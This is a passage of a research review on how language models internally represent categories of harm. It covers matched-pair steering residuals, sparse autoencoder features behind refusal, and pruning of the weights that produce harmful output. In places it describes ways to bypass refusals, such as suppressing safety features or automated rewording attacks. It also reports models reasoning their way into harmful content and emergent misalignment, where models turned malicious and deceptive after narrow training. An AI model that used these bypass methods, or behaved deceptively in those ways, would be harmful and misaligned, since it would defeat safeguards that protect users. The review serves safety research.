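The models agree, so the order is unlikely to be specific to one of them. It could still come from the prompts, since the pairs for all three models followed the same taxonomy and method of construction. Park and colleagues got similar results with a second set of 100 Alpaca instructions, but they changed only the requests they steered, and the residuals still came from the original pairs.

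Strong language is one possible source of the order. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, appended 71,583 words, one at a time, to harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B tended to refuse. They measured how far each word moved the activations along a direction associated with refusal. Sexual terms and slurs moved the activations furthest, and words such as "bomb", "gun" and "hack" ranked lower. This resembles Park and colleagues' order, in which adult content and hate come first and malware has little effect. But terms for the sexual abuse of children also ranked near the top, whereas Park and colleagues' child abuse residual had only a modest effect.

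### Illegal cannabis and heirloom tomatoes

A simple model shows what a category residual contains. Suppose the mean activation for a category's requests is a sum of parts:

harmless requests: baseline + topic

harmful requests: baseline + topic + harm + interaction

The harm term is the same for every category. The interaction is whatever is special about harm in this one, and we can define it so that the interactions average to zero across categories. If the pairs match exactly, subtraction cancels the baseline and the topic, so

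category direction = harm + interaction

The mixed set averages over categories and gives the harm term alone. Removing it leaves the interaction, which is what we want to study. (It also removes any part of the interaction that is parallel to harm. If hate differed from fraud only in seeming twice as harmful, its residual would be zero.)

If the harmless requests are about something else, another term remains:

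category direction = harm + interaction + (topic of the harmful requests − topic of the harmless requests)

The published pairs differ in subject as well as in harm. Park and colleagues match a plan for secretly growing illegal cannabis indoors with a plan for growing heirloom tomatoes. In a simplified example, three numbers represent harm, cannabis as a subject, and anything specific to drug-related harm. If the model has no special representation of drug-related harm, the cannabis request might be at (3, 1, 0) and the tomato request at (0, 0, 0). Subtracting the second from the first and removing the general harm component, (3, 0, 0), leaves a residual of (0, 1, 0), which is purely about cannabis. If the harmless request were instead about licensed cannabis growing, at (0, 1, 0), the residual would be zero. Averaging over many drug pairs doesn't remove the difference in subject if the harmless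 requests are all about something other than drugs.

Several other published pairs change more than the intent. A virus that deletes files becomes a tool that backs them up, and a pornographic screenplay becomes a romantic drama. A post that mocks an ethnic group becomes one that celebrates it, which keeps the topic but reverses the tone. The pairs for economic harm and fraud are closer matches, for example a fake invoice scheme and a proper invoice process, and these two categories had weak residuals. Poor matching could therefore have produced some of the strong effects. But Park and colleagues print only one pair per category, and malware has a weak residual despite its poorly matched pair.

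Requiring the two requests to share more words would not solve this, so someone has to check the topics separately. Son and colleagues required their matched prompts to have a word overlap of at least 0.5, which is the number of distinct words the two prompts share divided by the number that occur in either. The cannabis and tomato requests share 12 of 16 words, an overlap of 0.75, and would pass. Park and colleagues' two requests about tax refunds, one of which involves a stolen ID, share only 6 of 16 and would fail, although their topics match much better.

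Some categories of harmful request may have no exact harmless match. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that if two concepts always change together in the data, no analysis of those data can separate them. In CatQA, a request counts as adult content because it is sexually explicit, so any harmless partner must be less explicit. Questions about sexual health or the history of film censorship could serve as harmless requests on a related topic, but they would still differ from the harmful ones in both explicitness and harm.

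### Crossing kinds of harm with topics

Even perfect pairs would leave a problem, because each kind of harm comes with its own subject matter. The interaction for drug crime might reflect how the model represents harm involving drugs, rather than a category of crime. A crossed design, in which each kind of harm occurs with each topic, can separate the two:

| | Medicines | Laptops |
|---|---|---|
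| Fraud | Selling fake pills as real, or selling genuine ones | Selling broken laptops as new, or describing their faults honestly |
| Theft | Stealing from a pharmacy, or collecting a prescription | Stealing from a computer shop, or collecting an order |

Each cell contains a harmful request and a harmless partner, and the difference between their activations is

difference = harm + effect of the kind of harm + effect of the topic + remainder

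Subtracting the average of the two theft cells from the average of the two fraud cells cancels the topic effects. If the remaining difference reflects kinds of harm, a fraud-theft direction computed from the requests about medicines should also separate fraud from theft in the requests about laptops.

*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) uses a similar transfer test to study a different question: how harmful examples combine with an invitation to continue them. It computes an interaction direction from finance questions, as a difference between two differences. The direction still separated the conditions on new finance questions and on sports questions. The paper makes no causal claim based on this result.

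Zhang and colleagues applied a larger crossed design to harmful words. They combined 96 prompts with 24 pairs of a harmful and a neutral word, such as "bomb" and "garden", and appended one word at a time to each prompt. For each prompt and pair, they subtracted the activation with the neutral word from the activation with the harmful one. Just before the answer, a component shared by all prompts and words made up 30 percent of the squared length of these differences. Variation between prompts made up 32 percent, variation between word pairs made up 15 percent, and combinations of prompt and word pair made up the remaining 23 percent or so.

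At the appended word, by contrast, 70 to 88 percent was specific to the word. So the model had detailed information about which harmful word it was reading, but a common signal had replaced much of this by the time it began to answer. Information about kinds of harm could be lost in the same way, which is a reason to look for it in the request rather than in the template tokens. Zhang and colleagues also tested the shared direction only on combinations where neither the prompt nor the word had been used to estimate it. A study of fraud and theft could likewise hold out both topics and requests for testing.

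### Random directions and harmless topics

Park and colleagues compared their residuals with random directions in the experiment that measured how steering affects later layers, but not in the two on harm judgments and refusals. This is a concern because random directions flipped up to 83 percent of Llama's replies in Reblitz-Richardson's steering test. But the residuals partly serve as controls for one another. All 11 were scaled to the same length in each model, and several had almost no effect, so steering with a vector of that length doesn't by itself make a model answer "Certainly".

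The weak residuals need their own control, because scaling makes a residual that is mostly noise as long as a precise one. If two estimates of a residual from different pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.3, each would have a cosine of about √0.3 = 0.55 with the true residual, and only about half of the push would go in the right direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering works better when the individual pairs' differences point in similar directions. The political campaigning category ranges from lobbying to misinformation, so its differences may have been more varied than those for adult content. Unless the reliability of each residual is measured, a weak effect is poor evidence that the model has no specific representation of that kind of harm.

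Zhang and colleagues first tested random directions of the same length as each model's own direction, and these changed refusal rates by at most 2 percentage points. Because a random direction may disturb the model less at the same length, they then lengthened the random directions until the model's output on harmless prompts changed as much as it did with the model's own direction. This required 1.7 to 4.7 times the original length, and the model's own direction still had a larger effect on refusals in all eight models.

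However, comparing a residual with random directions can't show whether its effect comes from harm or from the topic, since a direction that represented only the topic of cannabis would also have a clearly larger effect than a random one. A harmless-topic control would test this. For the drug pairs, a researcher could take the mean activation on harmless requests about cannabis, such as questions about its history or legal status, and subtract the mean on harmless requests about gardening. The researcher would then remove any part along the general harm direction, scale the result to the residual's length, and steer with it in the same experiments.

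If the topic direction made the model answer "Certainly" as often as the drug residual did, the topic alone could explain the residual's effect. The model might still treat drugs as a sign of harm, but explaining the result wouldn't require a category for drug crime. A much smaller effect from the topic direction would make the topic explanation less likely. For hate, the control would need harmless requests with a hostile tone, such as a villain's speech in a play, as well as harmless requests about ethnic groups.

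### Perpendicular directions that affect each other

Steering along a category residual can change general harm in later layers, even though the residual is perpendicular to the general harm direction in its own layer. Suppose an activation has two numbers, one for general harm and one for hate, and the next layer adds the second to the first. Steering along the hate residual changes the activation from (0, 0) to (0, 1), which leaves general harm at 0. The next layer changes it to (1, 1), which has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the general harm direction, (1, 0).

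Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this kind of interaction in real models in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. They computed the usual refusal direction from harmful and harmless prompts, then trained a second, perpendicular direction that also controlled refusal. Removing either direction from the activations changed how strongly the other appeared in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter criterion called representational independence, which two directions meet only if removing either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer.

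They found several refusal directions that approximately met this criterion. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together made the model comply with more harmful requests, which suggests that they affect partly separate mechanisms. Park and colleagues didn't test their residuals for this kind of independence, and their third experiment suggests that many would fail. They added each residual at one layer and measured the cosine similarity between later activations and the general harm direction. Most residuals raised this similarity more than five random directions did on average, usually most in the middle or later layers.

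The hate residual may therefore raise harm judgments through the shared harm component. In that case, the model would have specific information about hateful content but only one general judgment of harm. To check this, researchers could add the hate residual and remove the general harm direction from all later layers. If the model went back to answering "No", the residual's effect would depend on the shared component.

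The category residual also depends on how the researcher measures general harm. Llorente-Saguer computed one harm direction from the largest value of each activation component across a request's tokens, and another from the last template token. Across four small chat models, the two directions were on average 73 degrees apart (a cosine similarity of about 0.29), though both separated harmful from harmless prompts well. Removing one general harm direction can therefore leave much of another in place, so part of the category residual may still be general harm.

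### Steering and ordinary use

A successful steering experiment shows that a direction can change a model's behaviour under the tested conditions but, as Joshi and colleagues argue in the case of refusal, it does not show that the direction is the mechanism the model ordinarily uses. One reason is the size of the steering vector. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) steered Qwen to put verbs into the past tense and Llama to translate English into Spanish. They compared the length of each steering vector with the typical change in activation between prompts with examples that demonstrated the task and prompts with scrambled examples.

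The effective steering vectors were 77 times as long as this natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. When Shih and colleagues shortened them to the natural length, they had very little effect. Replacing the activation at that layer alone with the one from the intact prompt had less than 2 percent of the effect of replacing it at that layer and all later ones. These results show that steering can produce the right answer without recreating the state that normally leads to it. The two settings were selected because steering worked well in them, so they don't show how common this is.

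Each of Park and colleagues' pushes was smaller, at 0.25 or 0.6 times the length of the general harm direction, but they added one at every layer. Each layer adds its output to the activation it receives, so earlier pushes carry over. If the direction and its length were the same in all 32 layers of Llama 3 8B, even the 0.25 pushes would add up to eight times that length. Scaling the residuals to a common length also hides how large they are in real requests. A residual could have a strong effect in the experiment but be too small to matter when the model reads an actual hateful request.

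Removing a direction helps test whether a model depends on it, which adding it can't do. Park and colleagues added residuals to harmless requests but did not remove them from harmful ones. The two can have different effects, as Maruyama and Pace found when they steered Olmo 3 7B with harm directions. Adding the directions sometimes made the model refuse nearly everything, while subtracting them lowered refusals only modestly. If removing the fraud residual from fraud requests changes neither the harm judgments nor the answers, the model probably doesn't depend on that residual, whatever effect adding it has.

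Shih and colleagues also report much stronger evidence that a model uses the information it represents internally. They trained a model to track a hidden state through a series of moves, then edited its internal record of the state without changing the visible text. The model applied the next move to the edited state in 80 percent of cases in one version of the task and 91 percent in another, compared with about 2 percent after random edits of the same kind. When they changed the next move, the result changed to match, so the edit had not just forced a particular answer.

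Researchers could run a similar experiment by replacing the fraud residual in a request with the self-harm residual, at its natural size, and then asking the model several questions about the request. If the model uses the category, its answers about who is at risk, which law might apply and what help to recommend should all change to fit self-harm.

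## Sparse features that cut across harm categories

Swapping a fraud residual for a self-harm residual treats each request as involving one kind of harm, but many requests involve several. An email that poses as a hospital to collect patients' card numbers is both fraud and a violation of privacy. K-means can assign such a request to only one cluster, and CatQA can list it under only one subcategory. If a model represents the two aspects separately, no division of requests into separate groups will match how it represents them.

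### A sum of features instead of one cluster

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few directions, called features:

activation ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + constant

The directions d are the same for every input. The strengths z depend on the input, are never negative and are nearly always zero. To get a feature's strength, the autoencoder scores the activation as a linear probe would, using a second list of numbers called the feature's encoder, and replaces any negative score with zero. In the standard version, training minimises

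(squared distance between the activation and the sum) + λ × (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

A larger λ leaves fewer features active. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 73,728 features for Gemma 2 2B, 32 times the number of values in an activation. Depending on the setting, 80 to 320 features were active at a time.

Suppose one feature stands for deceiving someone and another for exposing private data. Scams are at (2, 0), leaks of personal data at (0, 2), and the hospital email at (2, 2). With two clusters and equal numbers of each request, k-means can merge the hospital emails with either of the other groups for the same total squared error. With three clusters, the hospital emails get their own cluster, which hides what they share with the other two groups. The two features describe all three groups and preserve that overlap. Features also scale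 better, since ten features that can each be on or off allow 1,024 combinations, and a partition would need a cluster for each one.

Overlap of this sort would fit the finding of Joad and colleagues that different kinds of refusal share most of their top features.

### Safety features that other features hold down

In *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, Swain and Dutta (2026) searched for features that refusals depend on, including ones that are inactive when a model wrongly complies. They used transcoders, which are closely related to sparse autoencoders. A transcoder takes the input to one step of a layer and reproduces the step's output as a sum of features, so its features describe what the step computes.

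About 99 percent of features are inactive on any given prompt. Most have nothing to do with the prompt, but some would be active if other features didn't push against them. To find these, Swain and Dutta defined the counterfactual activation potential:

potential = drive × suppression × safety criticality

Drive measures how closely the model's activations match the feature's encoder. Suppression is the total activity of the features that inhibit the feature, weighted by how strongly each one inhibits it. Both are averages over refused prompts, rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the features under study. Safety criticality is the share of refused prompts that the model answers when the researchers set the feature to zero.

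They ran five models of up to 8 billion parameters on 86,157 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of harmful and harmless requests. For each model, they picked the 50 features that best combined frequent, strong and consistent extra activity on refused prompts. Between 78 and 100 percent of these features changed at least one refusal when individually set to zero. That threshold is easy to meet with up to 100 prompts per feature, but the most influential feature in each model changed between 54 and 82.5 percent of the refusals tested.

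Swain and Dutta also multiplied the activity of a feature's suppressors by eight without changing the prompt. This reduced the feature's activity by 42 percent on average and turned 29 percent of refusals into compliance, compared with 5 percent when they amplified random active features from the same layers. When an automated attack reworded refused requests until the model complied, the suppression of the highest-scoring features rose two- to fourfold. Restoring one feature to its earlier level brought back the refusal in only 27 of 182 cases, so refusal seems to depend on several features.

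The paper presents the score as high only when all three terms are high, but it can also be high when two terms are negative, because their product is positive. In Llama 3.2 1B, the feature with the second-highest potential (0.76) has a drive of −0.49 and a suppression of −2.61, both below average. In Gemma 3 4B, several features with two negative terms did lose activity under attack, so the ranking may still be useful, though not for the reason given.

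### Actions, framings and content

The finding about kinds of harm comes from ten features in Gemma 2 2B. Swain and Dutta gave another language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, examples of answers before and after they removed each feature, and asked it what the feature responds to. Six of the ten show the pattern:

| Apparent role | Requests whose refusal depended on it | Share of refusals lost |
|---|---|---|
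| Disclosing confidential information | State secrets, medical records, trade secrets | 0.85 |
| Short, direct commands | Orders beginning "steal", "spread" or "provide" | 0.82 |
| Instructions for crimes | Phishing, drug production, forged documents | 0.79 |
| Distributing existing material | Pirated software, conspiracy theories, hate speech | 0.66 |
| Indirect or fictional framing | Manipulation and deception told as stories | 0.56 |
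| Almost any harm | Nearly every category | 0.49 |

Swain and Dutta conclude that the features divide harm by what someone is doing (creating, distributing or disclosing), how the request is framed and what content is involved. These divisions cut across the usual taxonomies. For example, the distribution feature covers hate speech and software piracy, which CatQA or *AILuminate* would put in separate categories, but it doesn't cover requests to write new hate speech. If a model worked this way, clusters of its activations could match CatQA's categories no better than chance even though the model distinguished harms in detail.

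The evidence for this is thin, however. Nearly every request that depended on the distribution feature begins with "share" or "spread", and nearly every request that depended on the command feature begins with an action verb. AdvBench's stock openings are again a problem, because the features may respond to a verb at the start of a sentence. Rephrasing the requests as questions would show whether they do.

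Gemma 2 2B is also a base model, meaning it hasn't been trained as a chat assistant. It refuses mostly by deflecting or repeating the request, so we may learn little from the ten features about models that have learned to refuse. Swain and Dutta repeated their search on HarmBench and found largely the same features (33 of 39 in Gemma 3 4B, for example), but they report this only for three models other than Gemma 2 2B.

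They also argue that specialised features matter most because no other feature can replace them. But the ranking behind this claim is unstable. When they remeasured the features with their final method, the command feature's share fell from 0.82 to 0.65, and the disclosure feature dropped out of the top ten.

Features also divide harm differently from layer to layer. In *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) looked up the descriptions of autoencoder features that HarmBench requests activate in Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 3 the descriptions mostly concern single concepts such as lying or spying, and at layer 7 they mostly concern concrete scenarios such as making a bomb. More of the descriptions concern intent and deception at layer 11, and broad violations such as illegal activity at layer 15. Studies of different layers could therefore find different sets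 of harms.

### Refusal features and CoCoNot's categories

In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) took autoencoder features that refusal in Llama 3.1 8B depends on and recorded which ones were active on the 2,586 unsafe requests in CoCoNot. These requests fall into five categories: offensive language, dangerous or sensitive topics, false information, privacy violations and copyright violations. Most of the features were active on dangerous or sensitive topics, and often on one or more of the other categories too.

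This apparent overlap could result from the lenient labeling rule, which assigned a feature to a category if it was active on even one request there. If the five categories were equally large, each would have about 517 requests. A feature active on a random 1 percent of requests would then have a 99.4 percent chance of being active at least once in a given category, and would usually receive all five labels. Larger categories would also collect more features simply because of their size.

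The validation supports this explanation. Prakash and colleagues sampled 40 of their refusal features and 30 random features. Of the random features, seven were active on none of the five categories and 15 were active on all five. Three annotators saw each feature's description and the texts that activated it most, and chose the categories that applied, or "None". Their majority choices matched the activity-based labels with an accuracy of only 13.42 percent. Answering "None" every time would have scored 10 percent from the seven inactive features, if those counted as matches.

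The annotators may also be wrong, because strong activations on general text may not show what a feature does on harmful requests. But the mapping still can't establish that refusal features cut across harm categories. Comparing how often and how strongly a feature is active in each category would be more informative. A feature active on 40 percent of privacy requests and 2 percent of the rest is mainly about privacy, but the rule would give it all five labels.

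### Behaviour in reasoning traces

*HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also divides harm by what is being done, but in the model's own text. It uses reasoning traces, the intermediate steps that reasoning models write before they answer. The benchmark has 1,018 traces in which four models reasoned their way into harmful content, and it labels each of the 56,931 sentences with one of 16 behaviours. These include arguing against refusing, breaking a harmful task into steps and suggesting how to avoid detection, all of which can occur in a trace about fraud or drugs.

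Kakkar and colleagues computed a direction for each behaviour from activations averaged over the sentence. They highlight four pairs of behaviours that are easy to confuse or occur close together. For example, the directions for supplying harmful knowledge and for concealing harm were close to perpendicular in all four models. They take this as a sign that a model distinguishes how it is being harmful. However, this is weak evidence on its own, because most pairs of directions in a space with so many dimensions are close to perpendicular.

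Classification is a harder test, and the results were mixed. Kakkar and colleagues measured it with macro F1, a score that penalises both misses and false alarms, averaged over the labels. Detectors based on activations scored 0.70 to 0.85 at separating harmful sentences from safe ones, but only 0.25 to 0.50 with all 16 labels. The best of them, linear probes, ranked the correct behaviour first for 62 to 67 percent of sentences and among the top five for 97 to 98 percent. A small language model trained on the sentences' text reached a macro F1 of 0.64, so the activations did not reveal more than the words did.

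Part of the difficulty may come from giving each sentence exactly one label, since a sentence can break a task into steps and supply technical knowledge at the same time. If the activations reflect both, a detector that ranks the unlabeled one first is scored as wrong even though both apply. Allowing several labels per sentence would show how much of the drop is due to this.

### What a feature's name depends on

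A language model usually writes the description of a feature after reading the texts on which the feature is most active. *SAFER* (2025) counted features as safety-related if GPT-4o gave them the highest relevance score. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues considered automatic labelling too limited, so in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) they selected features without using descriptions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the highest-ranked feature they selected was often active on text about free speech and assembly, and the second had no recognisable pattern.

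In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) had a language model revise such descriptions by testing them on new examples and matched counterexamples. One feature was first described as knowledge of technology and troubleshooting, but the tests showed that it responded to informal French in texts on those topics. A revised description beat the original for 64 to 83 percent of features. These figures overstate the benefit of revising, because each original competed with up to four revisions. With four, a revision would win 80 percent of the time if all five descriptions were equally good.

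The features also depend on the autoencoder. Prakash and colleagues cite a finding that autoencoders trained from different random starting points share only about 30 percent of their features. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Three of four types of autoencoder recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, almost all common ones, yet explained 71 percent of the variance. An autoencoder trained on ordinary web text could similarly have a feature for crime but none for a rare kind of harm that the model represents.

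On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained autoencoders with versions that had some parts fixed or restricted to random values. The restricted versions did about as well as the fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on editing specific facts (0.73 against 0.72). A readable description is therefore poor evidence that a feature is one of the model's own categories.

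The number of features in a transcoder can also affect how finely it separates kinds of harm. Swain and Dutta's transcoders have 16,384 features per layer for Gemma 2 2B and 163,840 for Qwen3 8B. If the Qwen transcoders had separate features for phishing and fake invoices while the Gemma transcoders had a single feature for fraud, the difference could come from the transcoders' sizes rather than from the models.

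### Testing a harm feature

Swain and Dutta selected candidate features by comparing refused prompts with benign ones in general, so the feature for disclosing confidential information may respond to the harm or just to the subject of secrets and records. Harmless requests on the same topic, like the matched pairs described earlier, can separate the two. If the feature responds to the harm, it should be much less active when a patient asks for a copy of their own medical records. For the distribution feature, the harmless set also needs commands such as "Share a soup recipe".

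A second autoencoder, trained with a different random initialization and size, should contain a feature that has a similar direction and is active on the same requests. If only a group of narrower features matches the original, the original feature's boundary probably resulted from the dictionary's size. Training another autoencoder with fixed random directions would show whether an equally convincing "disclosure feature" appears without learned directions.

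Control features should come from the same layer as the features being tested and be active about as often and as strongly, since removing a very active feature disturbs the model more. In *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) recommend matching the size and location of the change when comparing methods, counting an answer as harmful only if it is coherent, and checking the result with a second automated judge. When many features were removed from the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, a second judge did not confirm most of the answers that the first had counted as harmful. This is less of a concern for Swain and Dutta, who removed one feature at a time and whose three judges agreed on about 94 percent of the labels for successful attacks in the base version.

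The intervention also has to be specific. When Marin-Llobet and Ferrando steered a model against a feature related to explosives, it stopped refusing a request on that topic but still refused an unrelated illegal one. This is the right comparison, but one example of each proves little. To test the disclosure feature, researchers could compare requests to reveal medical records, forge medical records, reveal trade secrets and forge trade secrets. If the feature represents disclosure, removing it should weaken refusals of both requests to reveal and leave refusals of both requests to forge unchanged. If it represents medical records, removing it should instead weaken refusals of the two requests about those records.

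## Parameters shared by different kinds of harmful output

Removing a feature changes a model's activations but not its parameters, or weights, which are the numbers learned in training that stay the same for every input. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) removed small sets of weights to find out whether a model needs the same ones to produce malware, hate speech and instructions for physical harm. Their main experiments therefore test what a model can write, not how it represents a request while reading it.

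### Scoring weights and removing them

The researchers disabled each model's refusals and recorded its answers to 412 AdvBench requests. They then estimated how much each weight contributed to those answers. The loss for an answer is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to that answer, so a likely answer has a low loss. The score for a weight w is

score = w × (slope of the loss with respect to w)

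Setting the weight to zero changes it by −w, which changes the loss by about −score. If w is 0.5 and the slope is −0.2, the score is −0.1. Removing the weight then raises the loss by about 0.1 and makes the answer about 10 percent less likely. The weights with the most negative scores do the most to support harmful answers. (The estimate treats each weight separately, so it can miss weights that substitute for one another.)

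Some of these weights also matter for ordinary text, so Orgad and colleagues calculated the same scores on everyday Alpaca instructions and spared every weight whose score ranked high in absolute value. The list of weights to spare was 10 to 18 times as long as the list of candidates for removal. They then pruned the remaining candidates, meaning they set them to zero. This removed about 0.0005 to 0.001 percent of the parameters, or at most about 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

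### How much harmful output fell

An automatic grader scored the answers from 0 to 1, giving low scores to refusals and to answers too vague to be useful. Orgad and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen2.5 models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, under several conditions designed to get around refusals. In one of the hardest conditions, the best settings reduced the scores on held-out AdvBench requests by 82 percent in Llama and by 95 and 91 percent in the Qwen models. These settings lowered accuracy on trivia questions by at most 5 percentage points.

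The reduction was smaller on a separate collection, HEx-PHI, where Llama's average score on 150 requests fell by about half in the same condition, from 0.67 to 0.35. This is partly because the AdvBench figures come from the best of many settings tried on the same requests. Some of the removed weights may also have been specific to AdvBench, which contains stock phrases and near-duplicates.

Two controls show that the choice of weights matters. Removing random weights had almost no effect, even when the researchers matched the number removed from each part of the model and the sizes of the weights. In the second control, they kept the top-ranked weights and removed the same number ranked just below them. This reduced harmful output, but less than removing the top-ranked weights did. The difference was modest in Llama and large in both Qwen models, so the boundary of the "harmful" set is rather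 arbitrary in Llama.

Pruning isolates some abilities better than others. Targeting weights for factual recall reduced factual accuracy and harmful output roughly in proportion. When pruning targeted harmful output instead, most other abilities stayed nearly intact, with the largest losses in following instructions.

Pruning had one side effect that ordinary benchmarks did not detect. Llama refused 2 percent of harmless questions about financial advice before pruning and 70 percent afterwards. The Qwen models still answered most of them, but often apologised first. Orgad and colleagues expected this, because models learn to refuse some financial requests. The change also means that some of the removed weights affect a sensitive topic and not only harm, a problem that also arose in the matched-pair experiments.

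### Transfer between categories

To test whether different kinds of harm share weights, Orgad and colleagues scored the weights on AdvBench prompts from one category, pruned the model, and tested it on another category. The test requests came from five HEx-PHI categories: adult content, hate speech, malware, physical harm and privacy violation.

They excluded prompts that belonged to both categories in a comparison. If a model used completely separate weights for malware and privacy violations, a request for malware that steals personal data would need both sets. If the malware prompts included such requests, the scoring would also pick out privacy weights, and removing them would reduce privacy violations. This would look like transfer even though the two categories shared no weights.

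With these prompts excluded, pruning for one category still substantially reduced harmful output in others. For example, weights identified using malware prompts also contributed to hate speech, physical harm and adult content. The paper reports this transfer for "almost all domain pairs". In a lab talk, Orgad (2026) explained that some pairs were missing from the comparison because too few prompts remained after the exclusions.

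The size of a reduction is a poor measure of how much two categories share. According to Orgad, transfer looked stronger in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model than in the larger one because the smaller model produced gibberish on harmful requests, which automatically scores near zero, while the larger model stayed more coherent.

Small samples also make weak transfers hard to interpret. Orgad and colleagues put the standard error at roughly 0.05 for all 150 test requests, and it would be about 0.11 for the 30 requests in each category. Each comparison also pairs two different categories, so there is no same-category result to show how large a reduction complete transfer would produce. A 60 percent reduction in hate speech after pruning for malware would be complete transfer if malware on new prompts also fell by 60 percent, but partial transfer if malware fell by 95 percent.

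### Overlap between the sets of weights

Orgad and colleagues also compared the sets using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of weights two sets share by the number of distinct weights in the two sets combined. Two sets of 100 weights that share 50 have an index of 50 / 150 = 0.33. In all three models, the sets for different harm categories consistently overlapped more with each other than with a set for answering trivia questions. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, Orgad and colleagues describe the overlap between the malware and physical harm sets as substantial, while the overlap of each with the trivia set was close to zero.

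The trivia control rules out the possibility that a few weights rank high for any text. It is less useful for ruling out a shared style, because trivia answers are short and many harmful answers are long sets of instructions. The Alpaca answers don't fully solve this problem, because they came with the dataset, whereas the models wrote the harmful answers. Weights for a model's own style could therefore score high in every harm category and still be pruned. The models' good performance on ordinary tasks after pruning suggests that this isn't the main explanation. A closer control would use each model's own answers to harmless requests on the same topics.

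### A shared step can hide separate categories

Even complete transfer would not show that a model has only one category of harm. Suppose its ability to write malware is s × m and its ability to write hate speech is s × h, where s is a shared step and m and h are separate skills with nothing in common. Setting s to zero removes both abilities.

Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments show the weights are necessary for harmful output, but not that they are sufficient. A model that keeps only these weights can't write anything. The rest of the process that produces harmful output could therefore contain many category-specific parts.

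Incomplete transfer would be a reason to look for parts of the model specific to one kind of harm. To test for them, researchers could make a small change to the method by adding answers about physical harm to the set of tasks to spare, then pruning for malware. This would select weights that matter for malware but not for physical harm, much as a category residual excludes the shared harm component. If removing those weights reduced malware much more than physical harm, and swapping the two categories gave the opposite result, the model would have parts specific to each.

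It is also unclear what the shared step does. At the talk, a listener asked whether the removed weights might support answering the user, or finishing an answer once it has begun. Orgad thought of them as a bottleneck through which information passes when the model generates harmful text. The paper's later tests don't fit a single narrow bottleneck. Removing refusal weights from five to seven consecutive layers disabled refusals as effectively as removing them from every layer. For harmful output, removing weights from a quarter of the layers wasn't enough in Llama, whichever quarter was chosen, and removing them from half wasn't enough in either Qwen model.

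Safety training may have created some of this organisation. When the researchers allowed a loss of 5 points in trivia accuracy, pruning reduced harmful output by 92 percent in the chat version of Llama but by only 48 percent in the version without chat training. They also compared successive versions of OLMo 3 7B with refusals disabled. When they allowed a loss of up to 10 points, pruning reduced harmful output by 39 percent after training on example answers and by 94 percent after further training on preferences between answers.

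Training a model to refuse many kinds of harm could make it process them more alike. But these comparisons measured how well harmful output separates from ordinary abilities, not how well pruning transfers between harms. Repeating the transfer test on each version of OLMo would show whether different harms also come to share more parameters. The versions differ in their total amount of training, so safety training may not be the only cause of differences between them.

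### Recognising harm and producing it

A model could use common machinery to write harmful text and still distinguish the kinds of harm when it reads a request. Orgad and colleagues tested part of this by asking pruned models whether requests were harmful and why. At first the models refused almost every request to explain a harm. Once the researchers got past these refusals, most of the ability was still there:

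| | Llama 8B, before | Llama 8B, after | Qwen 14B, before | Qwen 14B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Harmful requests called harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests called harmful | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |
| Quality of explanations (1 to 5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |

The paper's description of recognition as largely preserved is fair for harmful requests, but Llama also began to label nearly a third of harmless requests harmful, and Qwen's explanations became noticeably worse. Still, the models lost far more of their ability to produce harmful text than of their ability to recognise it. Further training on 30 harmful examples partly restored the harmful output, which also suggests that pruning had not erased the underlying knowledge.

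The weights for producing, refusing, explaining and detecting harm were mostly different, with Jaccard indices below 0.033 for every pair. Two random sets that each contain 0.001 percent of a model's weights would have an index of about 0.000005, so a value of 0.03 would be far above chance.

Small overlaps also don't guarantee independence, since removing refusal weights damaged explanations in both models. After a version of this intervention that removed far more weights, Qwen generated the explanation that a request about pirating software was harmful because "pirate software" is ambiguous and might refer to games about pirates.

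Orgad and colleagues could remove detection from Qwen while leaving most other abilities in place, but they couldn't remove it from Llama without severely damaging the model. A listener at Orgad's talk said this might reflect a real difference between the models or an inconsistent method, and suggested testing models of several sizes from each family. Orgad agreed that this would help.

None of these tests required the models to name the kind of harm. Some of this information probably survives pruning, since the models still gave good explanations, and explaining why identity theft is harmful requires different facts from explaining why hate speech is. A direct test would compare activations at the last token of the request before and after pruning. If the category residuals stayed the same while harmful output disappeared in every category, the model would represent the kinds of harm separately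 when it reads a request but use shared weights to produce harmful output.

### Sharing in emergent misalignment

Orgad and colleagues ran a second test of whether different kinds of harmful output share parameters, this time using emergent misalignment, in which further training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes the original example, in which models trained to write insecure code began to give malicious advice and act deceptively, but models trained on secure code did not.

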